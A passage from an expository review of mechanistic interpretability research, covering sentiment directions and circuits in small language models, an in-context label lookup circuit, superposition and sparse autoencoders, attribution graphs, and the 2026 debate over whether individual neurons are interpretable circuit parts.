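The researchers then patched along the direction in Pythia-1.4b, using 460 pairs of positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, all of which the model classified correctly. Swapping the component along the DAS direction in a single layer flipped 53.5% of the answers, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

The other four methods flipped only 12% to 17% of answers. DAS has an advantage because it is trained to maximize the effect of patching, and this training can find a dormant pathway instead of the one the model normally uses. However, DAS was trained only on the template reviews, and its effect still carried over to real ones. Searching for two or three dimensions instead of one lowered the share of flipped answers to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively, which suggests that the extra dimensions fitted the template.

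Removing the direction tests how much the model depends on it. In Pythia-2.8b, the researchers removed it at every token and layer, again starting from reviews that the model classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the loss as a share of above-chance accuracy is

$$\frac{100 - 62}{100 - 50} = 76\%$$

Random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. On full-length IMDB reviews, Tigges and colleagues found a drop from 100% to 57%.

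A random direction can be too easy a comparison, because removing it may change the activations much less than removing a sentiment direction does. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the space spanned by eight emotion directions, such as joy and anger, in two small Qwen2.5 models and compared the effect with random removals matched for the size of the change. A probe that used only the emotion directions classified the sentiment of tweets with about 90% accuracy, but removing them lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than the matched random removals did. On film reviews, the extra drop was under one point and could have been due to chance.

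This doesn't refute the Pythia result, because Khan and colleagues changed only one layer, so later layers could pick up sentiment from whatever remained, and they derived their directions from emotion labels instead of optimizing them for effect. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) removed a single emotion-based direction at every layer of three newer models. Accuracy at classifying film reviews fell by 5.5 to 37.2 points, compared with an average of at most 0.9 points for three random directions per model. The loss varies widely between models and methods, so the 76% is best treated as specific to Pythia-2.8b and one carefully chosen direction.

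Positive and negative sentiment could also have separate directions. Tigges and colleagues point out that the two descriptions can be equivalent. They found another direction, $x$, for emotionally charged words of either kind. If $y$ is the sentiment direction, $x + y$ represents positive words and $x - y$ negative ones.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that three small chat models process negative sentiment in earlier layers than positive sentiment. Patching in good news, such as an acceptance by a PhD program, had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, while patching in bad news had its largest effect at 14% to 27%. This doesn't rule out a single sentiment direction, because its positive and negative ends could arise at different depths. The score used for these effects measures sentiment only roughly, because most of its "negative" words are flat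 replies such as "okay" and "noted".

### The nine-head circuit

Tigges and colleagues used path patching, working backwards from the answer, to find nine attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete the template reviews. Some heads at the last word attend directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed" and raise the score of a word like "great". Others collect the sentiment at the second "movie", and later heads read it from there.

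| Role | Heads | Where they attend |
|---|---|---|
| Summary writers | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | From the second "movie" to the adjective and verb |
| Summary readers | 8.5, 9.10 | From the last word to the second "movie" |
| Mixed reader | 9.2 | From the last word to the adjective and the second "movie" |
| Direct readers | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | From the last word to the adjective and verb |

The route through "movie" matters, but each writer head contributes little to it. Patching what heads 7.1 and 7.5 send to the summary readers changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%, respectively.

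To connect the circuit with the direction, the researchers patched all nine heads' activity at the adjective and verb. This flipped 97% of the answers. Patching only along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%, so the direction carries much of the information the circuit uses, but the heads also rely on something else. The circuit has been tested less than the one for the name task, and it covers only one sentence template.

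### Sentiment stored at commas

A harder task gave stronger evidence that models collect sentiment at words that have none of their own. The task uses stories in which one character hates parties, another loves them, and both are invited to a gala. The model then has to complete "John feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do it.

Several of its heads attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". To measure the comma's importance, Tigges and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed and swapped the value vectors at different positions with those from a story with the opposite preferences. The logit difference fell by 38% when they swapped the phrases but not the punctuation, by 37% when they swapped only the commas and periods, and by 75% when they swapped everything.

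Punctuation mattered more when the preference was further from the rest of the story. The period after the preference had 0.29 times the effect of the phrase itself when the story continued immediately, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens came in between.

The researchers repeated the comma experiment in six other models and found an effect in all of them, though the split between phrases and punctuation varied. It was also about even in Qwen-1.8B, but in Mistral-7B swapping the punctuation lowered the logit difference by 100%, while swapping the phrases lowered it by only 16%. In Qwen-7B, the separate drops were 36% and 32%, but swapping both lowered the logit difference by 145%. Either source alone was apparently enough to preserve much of the logit difference, so the separate effects understate how much the model uses each.

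In real reviews, removing the sentiment direction only at commas also reduced Pythia-2.8b's accuracy, from 100% to 82%, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average reduced accuracy by 19 points, only one more than removing the sentiment direction alone. So most of what the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that direction.

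How much models rely on punctuation varies with the model and task. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on logic questions and set activations to zero. The periods and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the answer in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24, and none of Gemma's. But two Gemma models used punctuation in the party stories.

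### Neurons that write to the direction

Attention heads can move sentiment around, but they don't explain why "not hesitate" is positive when "hesitate" is negative. Tigges and colleagues suspected that MLP layers do much of this work. They compared each neuron's output weights in GPT-2 small with the sentiment direction. A few neurons were far more closely aligned with it than the rest, and several of these had recognizable triggers:

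- neuron 1605 in layer 3 responds to "hesitate" after a negation
- neuron 671 in layer 5 responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't"
- neuron 828 in layer 6 responds to "however" and similar phrases after something negative
- neuron 1237 in layer 6 responds to "but" after "not bad".

To explain the "hesitate" neuron, the researchers applied logit attribution to the neuron's input instead of a word's score. They compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Most of the difference in the neuron's input came from three attention heads and the layer 2 MLP, in which only a few neurons contributed much. One of these neurons responds to words such as "not" and "don't". One of the heads, in layer 1, attends from "hesitate" to the previous word when that word is "not", but doesn't when it is "always".

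Each of these neurons recognizes a narrow construction and adjusts the shared direction, whereas the 2017 unit tracks sentiment in general. The researchers call the examples anecdotal and didn't measure how much the neurons contribute to the model's answers.

### Learning labels from examples

In the template reviews, the model can use words such as "great" that it learned in training to associate with positive opinions. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts whose answers are arbitrary labels. A prompt might list pleasant sentences followed by "foo" and unpleasant ones followed by "bar", then end with a new sentence. Nothing in training links "foo" with pleasant things, so the model must infer the link from the prompt.

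The study used three models with three to four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Sentiment was only one of several distinctions in the experiments. Many of the main tests had twelve examples made of invented words, with classes such as words ending in "-om" and words ending in "-ak".

The margin, measured in nats, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 1 nat, the right label is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as the wrong one, and at 2 nats it is about 7.4 times as probable.

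In their account, the residual stream at each label works like an entry in a lookup table. The entry's value is the label itself, and its key is the class of the sentence before it. For a new pleasant sentence, heads find the entries with the key "pleasant" and copy their value, "foo". Two experiments in Qwen separate the key from the value. In one, Gao and Gao exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. In the other, they left the labels alone and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class. They then patched only the value vectors or only the key vectors that eight of the most selective heads read at the labels:

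| Change to the prompt | Full effect on the margin | Patching values | Patching keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
| One sentence replaced | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |

The label affects the answer through the values, and the sentence affects it through the keys. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the keys encode the sentence's class rather than its details.

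Patching both keys and values at the labels in every layer reproduced the full effect of swapping the labels. Gao and Gao note that this result provides no evidence. The two prompts are identical everywhere else, so the result would hold for any transformer, even an untrained one.

### Writers, readers and the gate

Gao and Gao describe these groups of heads in Qwen3-4B:

| Group | Size and layers | Function |
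|---|---|---|
| Repeat detectors | 16 heads, layers 1–9 | Mark a label that has appeared before |
| Writers | About 20 heads, layers 10–23 | Copy the class of each sentence to its label |
| Query heads | 2 heads, layers 22 and 23 | Encode the class of the new sentence |
| Readers | About 90 heads, upper layers | Find labels with a matching class and copy them |
| Copiers | Several heads, layers 30–35 | Turn what the readers collected into logits |
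| Brakes | 24 heads, layers 22–34 | Lower the logit of the latest label |

The readers are induction heads that match on a class instead of on an identical token. If $n$ of the $N$ labels match and each has an attention score of $L$, the non-matching labels have a score of 0, and the attention sink at the first token has a score of $L_{\text{sink}}$, softmax gives the matching labels a share of

$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{L_{\text{sink}}}}$$

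where $r$ covers all other tokens. With 6 matches among 12 labels, $L = 2$, $r = 0$ and $L_{\text{sink}} = 6$, the matching labels get about 10% of the attention. If $L_{\text{sink}}$ drops to 3, they get 63%.

The gate is a direction in the residual stream at the end of the prompt that encodes whether any label has appeared more than once, and it works by lowering the sink's score. Most text contains no list of examples, so a model that always copied labels would often be wrong. When Gao and Gao added the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching labels in three strong readers. Removing the 16 repeat detectors moved the gate signal only about halfway to its value for unrepeated labels, and the source of the other half is unknown.

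Training a small transformer from scratch suggests why a gate would develop. None of six training runs developed a gate when looking up the label always gave the right answer. When prompts without repeated labels had unpredictable answers, all four runs that learned the task developed one.

The readers attend more to recent labels, and the brakes counteract this bias. Removing all 24 brakes raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then favored whichever label came last.

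### Accounting for the answer

Logit attribution splits the margin among all heads and MLP layers. Their contributions added up to the model's margin with an average error of 0.045 nats in Qwen and 0.048 in SmolLM3. The close match confirms that the measurements left nothing out, but the sum has to match even if the explanation of the heads is wrong.

The split shows that the readers contribute little to the answer directly. With twelve examples, Qwen's average margin was 0.68 nats. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 nats, attention in layers 21 to 29, where most of the readers are, contributed 0.14, and the late MLP layers lowered the margin by 0.11.

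No head directly added more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats would need at least seven heads. Gao and Gao argue that the model uses so many heads because each head's output is limited, not because any one head lacks information. Their follow-up only partly supports this. Removing 17 of the top 20 readers caused a drop of 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Amplifying the other three fourfold reduced the drop to 0.46 nats, but amplifying them eightfold made the result worse, so the removed heads also supplied information that these three lacked.

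To measure how much of the effect passes through the readers, the researchers changed an example's class and patched in only the outputs of the top 20 readers. This reproduced about 60% of the effect in Qwen, roughly half in Llama, and all of it in SmolLM3.

The circuit matches the model less closely on its own. Keeping 79 named heads at the last position, along with the late MLP layers, preserved about 60% of Qwen's margin. Gao and Gao later added 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words. With these 189 of the model's 1,152 heads, the margin on one set of prompts was 1.44 nats, compared with 0.55 for the full model. This is 2.6 times the original margin, so the circuit does not closely match the model's behavior, although Gao and Gao call it complete in the layers where the lookup happens.

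Several of their predictions failed. The attention formula, fitted on prompts with twelve examples, overestimated the attention to matching labels in more than 90% of heads when prompts had eighteen. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which is divided among more labels as examples are added. They expected fine-tuning on longer lists of examples to strengthen the brakes, but it left them unchanged and made the readers about three times as important. They also predicted that removing the seven copier heads with the largest direct effects would reduce performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured reduction was 0.16 nats, with a margin of error that included zero.

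The account is limited to two classes, short sentences, and at most twelve examples. It also only partly explains the model's behavior with meaningful labels. With labels such as "animal" and "food", Qwen's margin was 5.40 nats when the labels fitted the examples and 0.35 when Gao and Gao swapped them. Half the sum, 2.87, is the effect of the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, is the effect of the words' meaning. The circuit explains the first effect, but most of the second comes from elsewhere in the model.

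### One unit, one direction or many heads

The 2017 study found sentiment in one unit, Tigges and colleagues found it in one direction, and Gao and Gao needed well over a hundred attention heads. These results don't conflict, because the researchers were asking different questions.

Whether a single unit tracks sentiment depends heavily on the network's architecture. An LSTM's gates favor representing a feature in a single cell, but nothing similar favors single units in a transformer's residual stream. A transformer without a sentiment unit may still represent sentiment just as clearly.

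A direction describes how the model stores sentiment, and removing it shows how much the output depends on it. Neither the direction nor its removal identifies the components that write or read it. Suppose 20 heads each add 0.05 along the same direction, for a total of 1. Removing the direction leaves 0, but removing one head leaves 0.95, so a search that tests one head at a time would find no important heads even though the direction is important.

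The circuit that carries information from the words to the answer has more parts at some steps than at others. In Qwen, two heads produce 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, but removing the most important reader head worsens the result by only 0.09 nats. Testing heads one at a time would have made the readers look unimportant, although removing 20 of them together worsens the result by 0.74 nats.

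In Gao and Gao's circuit, sentiment is only one possible key for looking up a label. The same kinds of heads also look up labels for topics and languages. The writer heads can store a class only if it is readable from the model's activations. When it was not, as with the third letter of a word, the models didn't learn the labels no matter how many examples they saw. A sentiment direction like the one in GPT-2 and Pythia could supply the sentiment key, but the two studies used different models and neither tested this link.

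## Neurons or learned features as the parts of a circuit

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers. Treating an MLP layer as one part hides a lot of detail, since it can contain thousands of neurons. Neurons are the obvious smaller parts to use because they already exist in the model. But for several years, most researchers thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret, so they trained a second network to find replacements, called learned features. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

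### One neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization suggested to Olah and colleagues that these don't share some subtle visual property, because it produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) proposes that some neurons respond to unrelated things because of superposition, in which a network saves neurons by spreading a feature over several that mainly detect something else. The image model InceptionV1, for example, spreads a car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. A later layer can still work out which one is present, as long as dogs and cars don't appear together.

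Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. In one, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "cat" as the direction (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both concepts, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own axis. In superposition, the layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, so no rotation can do this for all of them.

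### How two concepts fit into one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to check whether superposition can happen at all. The network squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance. The features are synthetic, and each is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

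With two features and a single stored number, the network can use $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. One feature then pushes the number up and the other pushes it down:

| Features | Stored number | Before ReLU | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) |

Recovery is perfect when only one feature is active and fails when both are. The ReLU removes the incorrect negative value for the absent feature, and without it, storing extra features never helps.

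Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the two features are active together. If they are equally important and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, storing both this way gives an average squared error of $p^2/3$. Storing only one, and always guessing the average value for the other, gives $p/3 - p^2/4$. At $p = 0.05$, the errors are 0.0008 and 0.016, so superposition has about 19 times less error. At $p = 0.8$, they are 0.21 and 0.11, so storing only one feature is better. The errors are equal at $p \approx 0.57$. Elhage and colleagues saw the same kind of switch in trained networks, where it happened abruptly.

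They also trained a network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. Neighbors in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so an active feature also produces a weak false reading for the features on either side. The network learned a slightly negative $b$, which removed most of these false readings.

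A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, so larger vectors have much more room for features. The toy model shows that superposition is possible and can be the best solution, but not how common it is in language models, because the researchers built the main condition, many independent and rarely active features, into the data. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

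### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store concepts as overlapping directions, a second network might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, often many times more than the activation vector $x$ has entries, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

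$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $f$ holds the activations of the learned features, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, usually of length 1. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, like the one that revealed the sentiment neuron, and it favors reconstructions that use few active features.

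Suppose $x$ is (3, 4) and the constants are zero. With the two original axes as features, the activations sum to 7. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) gives the same vector with an activation of 5, so the penalty is smaller. But the penalty also shrinks that activation. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at 4.95 instead of 5, so the rebuilt vector is slightly too short. Some autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

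Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic brought the method to wide attention with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study of a one-layer language model. According to Cammarata, the model's median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on the study's interpretability rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The learned features scored much higher, and similar autoencoders soon became the standard way to break up a model's activations.

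The rebuilt vectors are approximations, and even small errors can worsen a model's predictions. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit of learned features needs autoencoders at many layers, which could make the predictions worse still. Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to convert such losses into compute well, and that nobody yet knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality.

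### High scores on random networks

One common way to judge an autoencoder is to have a language model describe its features and then score the descriptions, much as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which erased what the models had learned.

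In many settings, the features of the random copies scored about as well as those of the trained models. Several measures of reconstruction quality were also similar. But the scores fell to near chance in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

A random network still passes on information about which word it has read. A feature active only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, even if the network was never trained. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas features in trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger for small models. This fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, who found clearly different scores for a trained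 one-layer transformer and a random one. So a good description score shows that a feature has a recognizable pattern of activity, but it is weak evidence that the model learned the feature or uses it.

### Attribution graphs and the Dallas example

To find circuits made of learned features, researchers have to connect features in different layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers rather than its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the reconstructed MLP output of that layer and later ones.

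The researchers put the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, which gives a replacement model. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at the values from the original run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear:

$$\text{contribution of } s \text{ to } t = (\text{activation of } s) \times (\text{connection from } s \text{ to } t)$$

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, using a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" lead to others that promote the name of a capital. These and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". The model therefore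 seems to work out the state as a separate step, though it never writes "Texas".

The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so the graph includes error terms that make up the difference. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets 1.6 from "Texas" (an activation of 2 times a connection of 0.8), 0.5 from "say a capital" and 0.4 from error terms. Then 16% of its total input of 2.5 is unexplained. The graph also holds the attention weights fixed, so it shows what the heads moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt but not why they attended to "Dallas". Kamath and colleagues tried to explain this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

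The graph also applies only to its own prompt. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) distinguishes such a graph from an account of the model's circuits that would hold across prompts.

### Circuits built from neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the second network is necessary. Besides the error terms, they point to two known faults of learned features. In splitting, a feature breaks up into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

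They argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Researchers had often used an MLP layer's output, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and the axes of that vector are arbitrary. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller for the same quality.

The second change was to the method for estimating each neuron's effect. In Llama and most other recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

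$$n = \text{SiLU}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot w_{\text{up}}), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

The first factor acts as a gate, because it is close to zero when $x \cdot w_{\text{gate}}$ is very negative. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats $\sigma(z)$ as a constant when it calculates gradients. If $z$ is 2, then $\sigma(z)$ is 0.88 and SiLU gives 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, so multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than SiLU's output. With $\sigma(z)$ held constant at 0.88, the product is 1.76, the same as the output. RelP also holds the normalisation divisors and attention weights fixed. It needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients took ten.

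They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers", for example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes". They ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, set every neuron outside the top group to its average activation, and measured the logit difference on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. A circuit of about 200 reproduced the model's behavior almost perfectly, and removing it eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

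Describing a circuit takes many more connections than neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. That is too many for a person to look through, though 200 neurons would be manageable.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The search returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

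These interventions are good evidence that the neurons affect the answer in the expected way. However, the diagram is tidy partly because it leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and some of the 23 it shows fit their groups loosely. For example, one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

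### The argument that neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the best-known evidence for superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread into InceptionV1's dog neurons, had been misinterpreted. If the network were storing the car feature in those neurons, later neurons should recover it from the combination, but Cammarata found none that did. Cammarata concluded that the connection was ordinary generalization from one kind of object to another and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

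Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer had been easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons would combine unrelated things.

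Neurons are harder to judge as circuit parts in language models, where a gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Its activation is the gate's output multiplied by a second factor. If the gate outputs 1.76, a second factor of 3 or −3 makes the activation 5.28 or −5.28, and the neuron adds opposite vectors to the residual stream in the two cases. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides the neuron's poles and treats them separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

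Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that gain related functions during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw the neuron's examples only after training might think they were unrelated.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) added measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models divide their MLP layers into many smaller networks (experts) and send each token to only a few. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

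AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Another model used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues also replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

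The 95% accuracy is easier to reach than it sounds. If a neuron is described as responding to Colorado, it is easy to predict that it will be inactive on a random passage about cooking, but harder on one about Utah. Errors also matter more for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and the 5% error rate applies to active and inactive passages alike, there would be about 50 false alarms for each correct detection. Using the description to write a new passage that activates the neuron is a stronger test, since a wrong description would rarely lead to such a passage.

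### How much depends on ignoring weak activations

Both Goodfire studies (Cammarata and most of the coauthors work there) focus on strong activations. Cammarata says the 90% estimate depends partly on the threshold. Lowering it tends to add related topics rather than unrelated ones. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates weakly on stories about other voyages and on the technology of the period.

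A weak activation can be hard to interpret but unimportant. Thousands of them could still add up to a large effect, which testing them one at a time would miss. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem by removing them together. The small rise in loss is good evidence that most of them contribute little to predictions on ordinary text.

Whether the rise is small depends on the scale used to measure it. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, a 2.9% increase would lower the typical probability of the right token by nearly 6%. Bushnaq's complaint about autoencoders also applies here, since a modest increase in loss can correspond to a lot of training compute. Serious damage to a rarely used ability can also leave the average loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

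The 92.2% figure also comes from one unusual model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep for each token if the loss may rise by only 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
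| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These are all dense models, which use every neuron for every token. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The 7.8% figure excludes an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, but ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

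So neurons are sparse in that most can be ignored for any one token, but far too many remain to examine. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, which control only the choice between two forms of a verb. A model needs many more to predict everything else about the next word.

The texts used to test neuron descriptions also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that researchers most need explanations for unusual inputs, where models may behave unexpectedly. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues had raised a similar concern about BERT.

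### What counts as one concept

The share of neurons with one job also depends on how broadly one defines a job. A neuron that responds to similar idioms in two languages could be counted as doing one thing or two. Cammarata treats this as mostly a matter of convention and cares more about why the things share a neuron. The reason could be generalization, which groups related things, or superposition, which would group unrelated things because they rarely interfere with each other.

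That difference is real but hard to judge from a list of examples. Someone who expects a connection can usually find one, and the path from "iy" to "do it yourself" is obvious only after watching the neuron develop. A useful control would be to mix the top examples of two unrelated neurons and measure how often raters still see one main theme. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

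Counting poles separately also raises the figure. A neuron that responds to tax law when positive and to birds when negative counts as two clean poles, although it is polysemantic by the older definition. This is reasonable for tracing circuits, because researchers can use the sign of the activation to see which subject the neuron is responding to. But the 90% can't be compared directly with earlier counts, because the models, the tools and the unit of counting have all changed. In 2023, automated descriptions by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues made only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons look interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

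Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on a single score, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What activates a neuron and what it writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused on what a neuron adds to the residual stream rather than on the texts that activate it. They interpreted these additions with the Jacobian lens. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

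One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" for two questions on different subjects. The questions ask about a password-cracking tool ("John the Ripper") and the author of the fourth Gospel ("John"). Without the answers, they look like clear evidence that the neuron is polysemantic. An automated description based on the neuron's activating texts doesn't mention the name.

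The neuron's output explains why it is useful to the model in both places. However, judging neurons by their outputs almost guarantees that they will seem cleaner. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so apart from a change of sign it can't add one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. It would seem mixed only if the vector itself combined unrelated concepts. The low figure shows that such vectors are rare, which didn't have to be the case, but it doesn't refute the older finding that neurons are active on unrelated inputs.

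Researchers can use this neuron to tell whether a model is about to say "John", but they can't tell from the neuron alone whether the model is processing a question about religion. To trace a circuit, they have to explain both what activated the neuron and what it did.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other objections to treating neurons as the parts of a circuit. One is that layers might use different codes, so that the same vector would mean different things at different depths. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of them. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

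### Other ways to divide up a layer

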